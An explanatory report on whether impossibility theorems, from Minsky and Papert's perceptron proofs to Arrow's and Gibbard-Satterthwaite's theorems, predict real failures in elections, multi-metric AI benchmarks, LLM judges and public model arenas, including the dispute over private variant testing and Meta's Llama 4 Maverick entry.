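# When do axiomatic impossibility results predict real failures of machine learning systems?

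## What does an impossibility theorem say, and when does it count as a prediction?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method in a stated class can satisfy every requirement on a stated list. In the most famous example, from economics, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options meets a handful of conditions that most people find reasonable. Researchers have since proved similar theorems about machine learning systems, including one showing that several common definitions of fairness for risk scores conflict except in special cases. Critics often cite these proofs as warnings that a system in use is bound to go wrong. A proof alone cannot show whether the system did go wrong, or whether it did so for the reason in the proof.

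An axiom in an impossibility theorem is a formal condition that a method has to meet on every admissible input. The set of admissible inputs is the domain, and a violation is an input on which a method breaks an axiom. In machine learning the method is usually a model, a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Training adjusts those numbers on examples to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A classifier is a model whose output is a category, such as "spam" or "not spam". A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, with an agreed way of scoring, that developers use to compare models.

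A newspaper's table of election results can show how these theorems work. Suppose the editor wants every percentage rounded to the nearest whole number and the column to add up to 100. Three parties with a third of the vote each get 33, 33 and 33, which adds up to 99. Changing any of these figures to fix the total would break the rounding rule, so no method satisfies both axioms on every table. If the fractional parts are evenly distributed, about one three-party table in four has this problem. The discrepancy is only one percentage point, and a footnote is enough to deal with it.

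### The logical form

Written out in full, the typical theorem reads: for every method M in a class C, there is some input x in the domain D on which M breaks at least one of the axioms. The order of the phrases matters. The troublesome input can differ from one method to the next, and so can the axiom that gives way. (Some axioms compare a method's outputs on two inputs, in which case x is a pair.)

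An impossibility theorem holds if every method violates at least one axiom on at least one input. That input may never occur in practice. If it does, the violation may be slight, as in the newspaper example, and even a large violation may affect something nobody relied on. Whether a violation occurs at all depends largely on which inputs the method receives. An editor who prints only tables whose shares are already whole numbers, for example, can always satisfy both axioms.

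Researchers who prove these theorems know that the results depend on their assumptions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns false statements by text-generating models, notes that the impossibility disappears when the theorem's assumptions fail. Its example is a case where the pieces of knowledge to be combined already agree, or where only one fact is relevant to the question, but the paper warns against expecting easy gains from this exception. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such results across the field in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some were too specific, or relied too heavily on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

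*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis containing sixteen formal results, sets a higher standard. It argues that each impossibility result should come with a computable condition for where the trouble starts, a figure for how much harm a violation does, and a design rule that follows from both. A theorem in that form would be close to a forecast. Arrow's theorem has no such figure, and anyone who wants to know how often real elections run into it has to count the cases.

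### Three kinds of result

Impossibility results call for quite different responses. In some, including the rounding example, Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorem, the axioms conflict, so a method can satisfy some of them but not all. Better engineering does not remove such a conflict. Somebody has to choose which axiom to give up, or show that the inputs that cause the conflict do not arise.

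Other proofs show that a class contains no object of a certain kind, for instance that no machine of a given design computes a given function. There may then be nothing to trade off. Avoiding the limit means using something outside the class, and how much the theorem matters depends on how hard that is.

Other results are plain counterexamples, which show that one named method breaks one named axiom. For example, rounding every figure up turns 33.2 into 34, which breaks the nearest-whole-number rule, but a different rounding method fixes this. Such a counterexample can be a serious finding about a popular method, but it isn't evidence that the task is impossible.

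### Four tests

Predicting from a theorem that a working system will fail requires extra premises. The system has to belong to the class the proof covers, the inputs that cause the problem have to occur in its data, and someone has to rely on the property that breaks. This report uses four questions to check whether those premises held. In these questions, a failure means that a system was observed doing worse at its task than its users had reason to expect, and a harm means a failure that left identifiable people or institutions worse off.

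1. Did the theorem precede the failure?
2. Is the mechanism in the proof the mechanism of the failure?
3. How frequent and how large is the violation?
4. Was anyone harmed?

It matters a good deal whether a theorem came before or after the failure it describes. Researchers wrote many impossibility theorems to explain failures they had already seen. They chose the axioms and the class of methods with the failure in mind, and adjusted them until the failure followed. Such a theorem can improve our understanding, but it is weak evidence that the next theorem, about a system that has not yet failed, will be right, because it was never tested against an outcome that researchers didn't already know. Selection weakens the evidence further, since people remember the theorems that match a known failure and forget the ones that match nothing. A theorem written after a failure can still count as a prediction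 if it points to further failures that nobody had yet observed.

Mechanism matters because a system can meet all the conditions of a theorem but fail for an unrelated reason, such as bad data. A practical check is to change the system so that it no longer meets the theorem's assumptions. If that also fixes the failure, the cause is probably the one described in the proof.

### The perceptron and XOR

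The perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is an early test case for these questions. It is an ancestor of today's neural networks, which are models built from many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, defined the perceptron as a device that adds up evidence. Simple detectors each produce a 0 or a 1, and the machine multiplies each of these by a number called a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt had shown that training would find suitable weights whenever they existed, but this left open which tasks had suitable weights.

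XOR, short for "exclusive or", has none. It is the function of two inputs that gives "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on them:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, with the two "yes" corners diagonally opposite each other. No straight line separates them from the two "no" corners.

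Adding one unit is enough to take a network outside the class the theorem covers. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives an example with a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output that switches on only when both inputs are on. The inputs feed the output with weight 1 each, the hidden unit feeds it with weight −2, and the output's threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the sum is 1 and the answer is "yes". With both on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the answer is "no". A designer can get the same effect without a hidden unit by supplying the product of the two inputs as a third input.

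The size of the violation depends on the data. A perceptron that answers "yes" whenever at least one input is on gets three of the four cases right, and if the two inputs are never on together, it makes no mistakes.

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered much more than XOR. They limited each detector to a fixed number of image points, or to a small disc, because a detector that received the whole image could compute the answer by itself. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote. Under the limit on points, they proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of active points is odd, which is XOR extended to many inputs) only if at least one detector receives every point in the image.

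Their proof for connectedness, the property of being all in one piece, needs only four figures. The first is in two pieces and is much longer than any detector's disc. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. Each change alone must raise the weighted sum above the threshold for the machine to classify the first three figures correctly. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes adds the two increases together. This puts the sum even further above the threshold, and the machine wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The argument is the XOR proof with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

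### What happened to the field

Perceptrons were already failing in practice before Minsky and Papert published their book in 1969. They themselves reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but deteriorated fast as the tasks got harder. Olazaran traces the specific weaknesses to the early 1960s. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, and in 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems, singling out telling a figure from its background as one of the most baffling.

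The theorems explain only some of the difficulties that researchers faced. The connectedness theorem explains the trouble with figures and backgrounds, at least for machines with local detectors. But the obstacle that wore researchers down was the lack of a reliable rule for training hidden units, which they knew would extend what a network could represent. Bernard Widrow, who led a group at Stanford, told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". His group had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas by about 1966, and a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics.

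No theorem in the book proved that multilayer networks could not be trained. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem. Researchers rejected it in the 1980s, when they learned to train hidden layers by passing the output error backwards through the network. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recounts that one such network learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training, and wonders whether we should be more impressed that it learned or that it took so long. Multilayer networks now underlie all the leading AI systems. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That may be a fair description of the guess, but the book's theorems are still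 true.

Researchers also disagreed about whether breaking these particular requirements amounted to failure, and the answer depends on what the machine was for. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out in a 1970 review that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and can hardly tell by looking which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. A machine with the same limits was therefore no disappointment to someone modelling human perception. Minsky and Papert instead compared the machine with an ordinary serial computer, which can do both tasks with a simple program.

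The book's role in the decline that followed is still disputed. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that it had stopped the flow of papers on perceptrons. Olazaran sees it as the last push in a crisis already well advanced, and argues that the step from limits on single-layer machines to abandoning neural networks altogether was social, not logically necessary. In a later article, he links this reading of the proofs as grounds for abandonment to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach that programmed explicit rules and had the support of the main military funding agency. Olazaran is a sociologist who starts from the premise that evidence alone never closes a controversy, so his conclusion is to be expected. The departures in the mid-1960s are stronger evidence that the decline began before the book, though Minsky had been raising his objections publicly since about 1960, and they may have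 contributed to the decline before they were theorems. Bottou (2017), who wrote the *Foreword* to the book's reissue, came to think that whether it killed perceptron research was the wrong question, and that it was more interesting to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood about the gaps in that research.

Papert conceded that there was some hostility behind the book, and that it was motivated partly by money going to applications he considered misleading. He also conceded that people took it as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown much less. The recorded harm was to research budgets and careers. Rosenblatt's grants had nearly run out by the time he died in 1971, but a colleague at Cornell blamed this on a new law tying military research money to military needs. If the book contributed to such losses, it did so because readers applied a theorem about one class of machines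 to machines outside that class.

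## How often do the voting paradoxes behind Arrow's theorem occur in real data?

Arrow's theorem is harder to misapply than the theorems in *Perceptrons*, because it covers every rule for turning several rankings into one. Its practical importance depends mostly on the rankings being combined. Many combinations produce no paradox, and researchers have counted how often paradoxes occur, first in elections and more recently in comparisons of AI models.

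### Arrow's theorem

The theorem grew out of an example that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank three options:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle, in which each option loses to another, so majority voting doesn't produce a group ranking even though each voter has an ordinary one.

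Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. His axioms apply to two or more voters and three or more options:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking with no cycles, although ties are allowed.
- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
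- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule satisfies all five. Majority voting on each pair of options fails only on social ordering.

The proof uses Condorcet's example again, with groups in place of the three voters. A group is decisive if the result follows its members whenever they all agree about a pair. Pareto optimality makes the group of all voters decisive. If a decisive group is split into two parts, the first part can have voter 1's ranking, the second part voter 2's, and everyone outside the group voter 3's. Both parts prefer B to C, so the result ranks B above C. If the result also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers C to A. Otherwise A must be below B, and the second part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers A to B.

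So one part has prevailed over all the other voters on one pair, and by independence it always will on that pair. It also prevails on every other pair. To see why, suppose it prevails on A over C, and take any other option D. Suppose also that its members rank A above C above D, while all other voters rank C above both A and D. The result ranks A above C because the part prevails, and C above D because everyone agrees. It therefore ranks A above D, whatever the other voters think of that pair. Repeating this step and its mirror image covers every pair, so the smaller part is decisive too. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

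Most voting rules in use avoid cycles by giving up independence. The Borda count awards points by place on the ballot. With three candidates, first place can earn 2 points, second 1 and third 0. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, describe an electorate in which 60% rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Per 100 voters, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins. If C drops out, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though nobody had ranked C above B. Defenders of the Borda count see some merit in letting C affect the result, because the minority put C between B and A, which may mean they feel more strongly about the choice between A and B than the majority do.

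### Preferences along a line

The proof depends on universal domain because it assigns the three rankings of Condorcet's example to voters as needed. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black had already described a condition that excludes this combination. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With room temperatures, for example, some people prefer 18 degrees and others prefer 22, but nobody would rank 20 as the worst of the three.

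It follows that, of any three options on the line, no voter puts the middle one last. This prevents a cycle. In a cycle, every option loses one contest, so the left or right option must beat the middle one. Suppose the left one does. Every voter in that majority ranks the right option last, so the same majority also prefers left to right. The left option then wins both its contests, which can't happen in a cycle. The same argument applies if the right option beats the middle one. With an odd number of voters, which rules out ties, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's axioms except universal domain.

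In Condorcet's example each option comes last for one voter, so no ordering along a line will work.

### Cycles in elections

Political scientists long disagreed about whether cycles were common. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that cycles undermined the idea of a majority will. If every option loses to some other, whoever controls the order of the votes may be able to control the outcome. Theory seemed to support Riker, because when voters care about several issues at once, an unbeaten option exists only if their preferences have a symmetry that is very unlikely in a large electorate. But Riker had to infer preferences in his historical cases, which included congressional fights over slavery, because the votes had not recorded anyone's full ranking. Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence did not support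 the claimed cycles.

Surveys offer firmer evidence. Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They converted the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey to check whether they could have missed a cycle by chance. For 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of these samples contained a cycle. They found five cycles among all 8,099 sets of three options, including sets well below the winner.

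I would treat this as strong evidence about national electorates and weak evidence about legislatures, where Riker found several of his cases.

 

However, earlier researchers found probable cycles in Denmark's 1994 election and the 2016 US presidential election. Desai and Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat all others, although every election had at least one party that no other could beat.

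Ranked ballots record voters' preferences directly, so no survey is needed. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) looked for a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head to head, in 1,936 elections. There was none in 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish ones and 0 of 328 Australian ones, which is under 1% overall. The two American cases were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, there would have been no cycle. In the other case, a 2022 school board race in Oakland, officials first announced the wrong winner because of an error in the counting algorithm, which is a different mechanism from the one in Arrow's proof.

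Real voting rules also violate independence in elections without a cycle. Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022 used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. The Republican Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, meaning he would have beaten either rival head to head, but he was eliminated first. The Democrat Mary Peltola then beat the other Republican, Sarah Palin. On the same rankings, Begich would have won if Palin had not run. Such cases may be fairly common, since the Condorcet winner came first in only 79% of presidential elections in Barbaro and Kurella's data. Arrow's theorem does not explain these cases, because a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would have avoided the problem.

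### Cycles in random rankings

These rates are far lower than in some mathematical models, where cycles are almost unavoidable. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. For example, 99 options can be divided into 33 separate sets of three. The chance that none of these sets has a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least about 85%.

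Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. With n options and at least three voters, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows. This holds for uniformly random rankings and also for the Luce model, in which more popular options have larger weights. A voter in that model fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each next option with a probability proportional to its weight.

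The result is consistent with the election data. In the Luce model the constants depend on the number of voters. When the weights differ and there are enough voters, the majority in each pair almost always favours the option with more weight, so cycles are rare. Cycles become likely when a few voters rank many options of similar appeal. That may describe the people who compare answers to train a reward model, but a national election has millions of voters and a handful of parties.

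Results from small online polls are closer to what the random models predict. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free voting website. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the others may have had ties instead of cycles, since ties are more likely with so few voters.

### Metrics as voters

A benchmark with several metrics faces the same problem as an election, with models as the candidates and metrics as the voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied HELM MMLU, which tests language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and also records their running time and the length of their output. On Formal Logic, three of the models had these results:

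| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, lower time and shorter length are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The three metrics give exactly the rankings in Condorcet's example.

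Whether this cycle matters is less clear. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so the differences in length amount to an extra character. Majority voting nevertheless weighs length as heavily as accuracy, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 even though its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower.

Averaging a model's ranks across the metrics always produces an overall ranking, but this method is equivalent to the Borda count and violates independence. Gordienko and colleagues demonstrated this on High School World History with the 15 most accurate models. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, it came last of the 16, and Opus fell to fifth behind the other two. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, so the other models' accuracy ranks stayed the same. It was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Opus down one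 place on time and left GPT-3.5's time rank unchanged. That worsened Opus's average rank by a third of a place, and the change in length ranks could have worsened it by at most another third. Opus and GPT-3.5 must therefore have been nearly level before Llama 2 was added.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and rank flips in 44, but a single violation was enough for a subject to count. The search for cycles covered 20 combinations of three metrics and up to 1,540 sets of three models for each, or up to about 30,000 possibilities per subject. A subject counted as having a rank flip if any of the 105 pairs of original models swapped order.

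Their other counts give a better idea of how common the problem is. They tested 3,486 settings, each a set of models paired with a set of metrics, on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 settings (40.9%).

These averages depend heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics measured accuracy and differed only in how they treated extra text and formatting, so together they acted almost like a single voter. With three accuracy metrics, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric (time or length), it did so in 99.94% of cases, because the two accuracy metrics nearly always agree and can outvote the third. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, the figure fell to 80.84%,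 so about one case in five had no consistent majority ranking. This last combination is the most relevant for someone who wants to trade accuracy against efficiency.

Metrics can disagree without causing a cycle. On Human Aging, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The June version was also second on both accuracy and time, so it beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

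Measurement noise can matter about as much as the paradox. In about a third of the cases where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent majority ranking, changes of up to 10% in running times could alter that ranking. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations ago, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The study counted violations but did not identify anyone who chose a worse model because of a cycle or a flip.

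### Varied tasks and unstable rankings

Benchmark tasks can also be treated as voters. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) distinguished ordinal benchmarks, which combine the rankings from each task, from cardinal benchmarks, which combine numerical scores. They measured how much each benchmark's tasks disagree about the ranking of models, which they called diversity, and how sensitive the benchmark is to irrelevant changes. In *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package for these tests, such changes include adding weak models and altering a metric in ways that should not matter.

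Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse ones were less stable. This is awkward for benchmark designers, who usually add tasks to test a wider range of abilities. A benchmark is most stable when all its tasks rank the models the same way, but then the extra tasks add little to the ranking. Arrow's theorem cannot fully explain this trade-off, because the trade-off also appeared in cardinal benchmarks, which the theorem does not cover.

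### Language models as judges

Many developers use a language model to judge the answers of other models. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, ranks models by how often the judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. This works well only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it favours A over B and B over C, it also favours A over C.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether two LLM judges had transitive preferences over the answers of 20 models. On sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for about 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21% to 23%. One cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which affected more than 96% of instructions when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes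 non-transitive even when the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias wasn't the only cause. The mechanism differs from Arrow's, because his theorem assumes that each voter's own ranking is consistent.

Averaging removed most of the inconsistency. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models, though milder inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If one quality score per model explained the results, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%.

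Small discrepancies like this can change the order of closely matched models. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. The order of two models thus depended on a third, the baseline, much as it does in a violation of independence.

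Their remedy was to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins into one quality score per option. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The small gain suggests that the original baseline had not distorted the broad ranking much, even though many exact positions were unreliable.

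### Why elections and benchmarks differ

Voters tend to agree roughly on where the parties stand. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale, and that they seldom ranked centrist parties last. Preferences were not strictly single-peaked, because in a large electorate somebody holds almost every possible ranking, but the rankings that broke this pattern were rare enough to avoid the voting paradoxes.

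The 2017 Dutch election shows how this prevents cycles even in a close contest. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results, which had margins of 15 and 8, would create a cycle. The only voters who push both results in the required direction rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 50 respondents did so. Producing the cycle would take 16 more of them, with no other new voters to offset them.

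When the voters are three metrics, a single unusual ranking is a third of the electorate, so they lack the protection that a large number of voters provides. Designers also tend to choose metrics because they measure different things, such as accuracy and speed, and a more accurate model is often slower. Gordienko and colleagues found that single-peaked rankings were less common when the metrics agreed less, when they included efficiency, and when there were more models to rank.

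Leaderboards also usually rank every entry, whereas an election for a single office needs only a winner. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 OpenML datasets, counting accuracy, training time and testing time as one vote each. On 61 datasets, some classifier beat each of the others by majority vote, but majority voting gave a full consistent ranking on only 40.

Arrow's theorem came decades before these benchmarks, and the Formal Logic cycle and the Llama 2 flip follow directly from the conflict between its axioms. For multi-metric rankings, it therefore counts as a successful prediction of violations, though not yet of harm. Unlike election officials, benchmark designers can decide how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth and combine the numbers, so that the theorem no longer applies, or publish the metrics separately and let users choose. When no model beats all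 the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without a winner.

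## Did voting theory foresee the gaming of AI leaderboards?

Arenas rank AI models by public vote, and the companies competing for the top places decide which models to enter and how many. Both voters and companies can therefore influence the result. Economists and philosophers had studied dishonest votes and tactical candidates in elections long before arenas existed.

### How an arena ranks models

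The best-known arena began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now simply Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. If models A and B have quality scores a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

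exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, odds of 1.5 to 1, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time, even if the two never meet. If they do meet and A wins only half the votes, no set of scores fits all three results exactly. The fitted scores are then the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

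Arena displays scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70. The leading models are close together on this scale. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first model on Arena had a win rate of only 58% against the twentieth, which is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place.

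### Clones and tactical votes

When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle. He nominated her best friend as well, and won with 13 votes to their 12 and 11. He told this story of exploiting a clone in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), which made the idea precise. A group of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, when an outsider wins, which outsider it is.

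In Tideman's class the clone hurt Michelle by splitting her vote. Under the Borda count a clone can help, as in the earlier example with 60% of ballots in the order A, B, C and 40% in the order B, C, A. C is next to B on every ballot, so it is a clone of B, and adding it makes B win instead of A. Because other rules, including instant-runoff voting, are independent of clones, the Borda count's violation is a counterexample about one method, not an impossibility theorem.

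It matters for arenas because the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the Borda ranking when every pair of models receives the same number of votes, as Hays and colleagues prove. If an arena's visitors had the preferences above, the maker of B could move it ahead of A by entering C, no matter how many votes the arena collected.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that choose one winner from voters' complete rankings of three or more options, each of which is able to win. Under any such rule except a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem concerns a single voter, but the effect is easier to see with a group. Suppose the 60% who prefer A in the Borda example pretend to like C more than B. Per 100 voters,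 A then gets 120 points, C gets 100 and B gets 80, so A wins. Honest ballots would have elected B.

### Private tests and identical copies

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several unreleased models under anonymous labels, then publish a score only for the one they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs.

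A model's arena score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck in which votes it received. The highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one, so it is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, in the arena without telling its operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

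The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap between them is not surprising. If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, a company that published the better of two such copies would gain about six points on average. Six points is a tiny difference in quality, but it can move a model up a place or two where scores are this crowded.

How much a company gains from testing many variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process, but their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from 10 in a summary. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected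 this to disappear as new votes came in. LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a reasonable defence of choosing between variants that really differ, if arena voters' preferences are a good guide to quality, but it does not justify publishing a score inflated by luck.

The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing wording had not made this clear.

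Companies whose models appear in more battles also receive more of the public's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added arena data helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

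Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, while LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%. LMArena's figure included models with public weights but more restrictive licences, which Singh and colleagues counted separately at 29.7%. Their two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

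### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. The version Meta released for download was a different model.

LMArena responded within days, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog on 8 April (Willison, 2025). It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the arena entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what LMArena expected from providers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, said it would add the downloadable version to the arena, and tightened its rules.

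The downloadable version ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which also quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported.

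The voting rule did not fail in this case. The arena may have ranked the experimental model quite accurately, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Testing 27 private variants may have helped Meta choose which to enter, but Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores and so could not measure any benefit.

### An extra draw of luck

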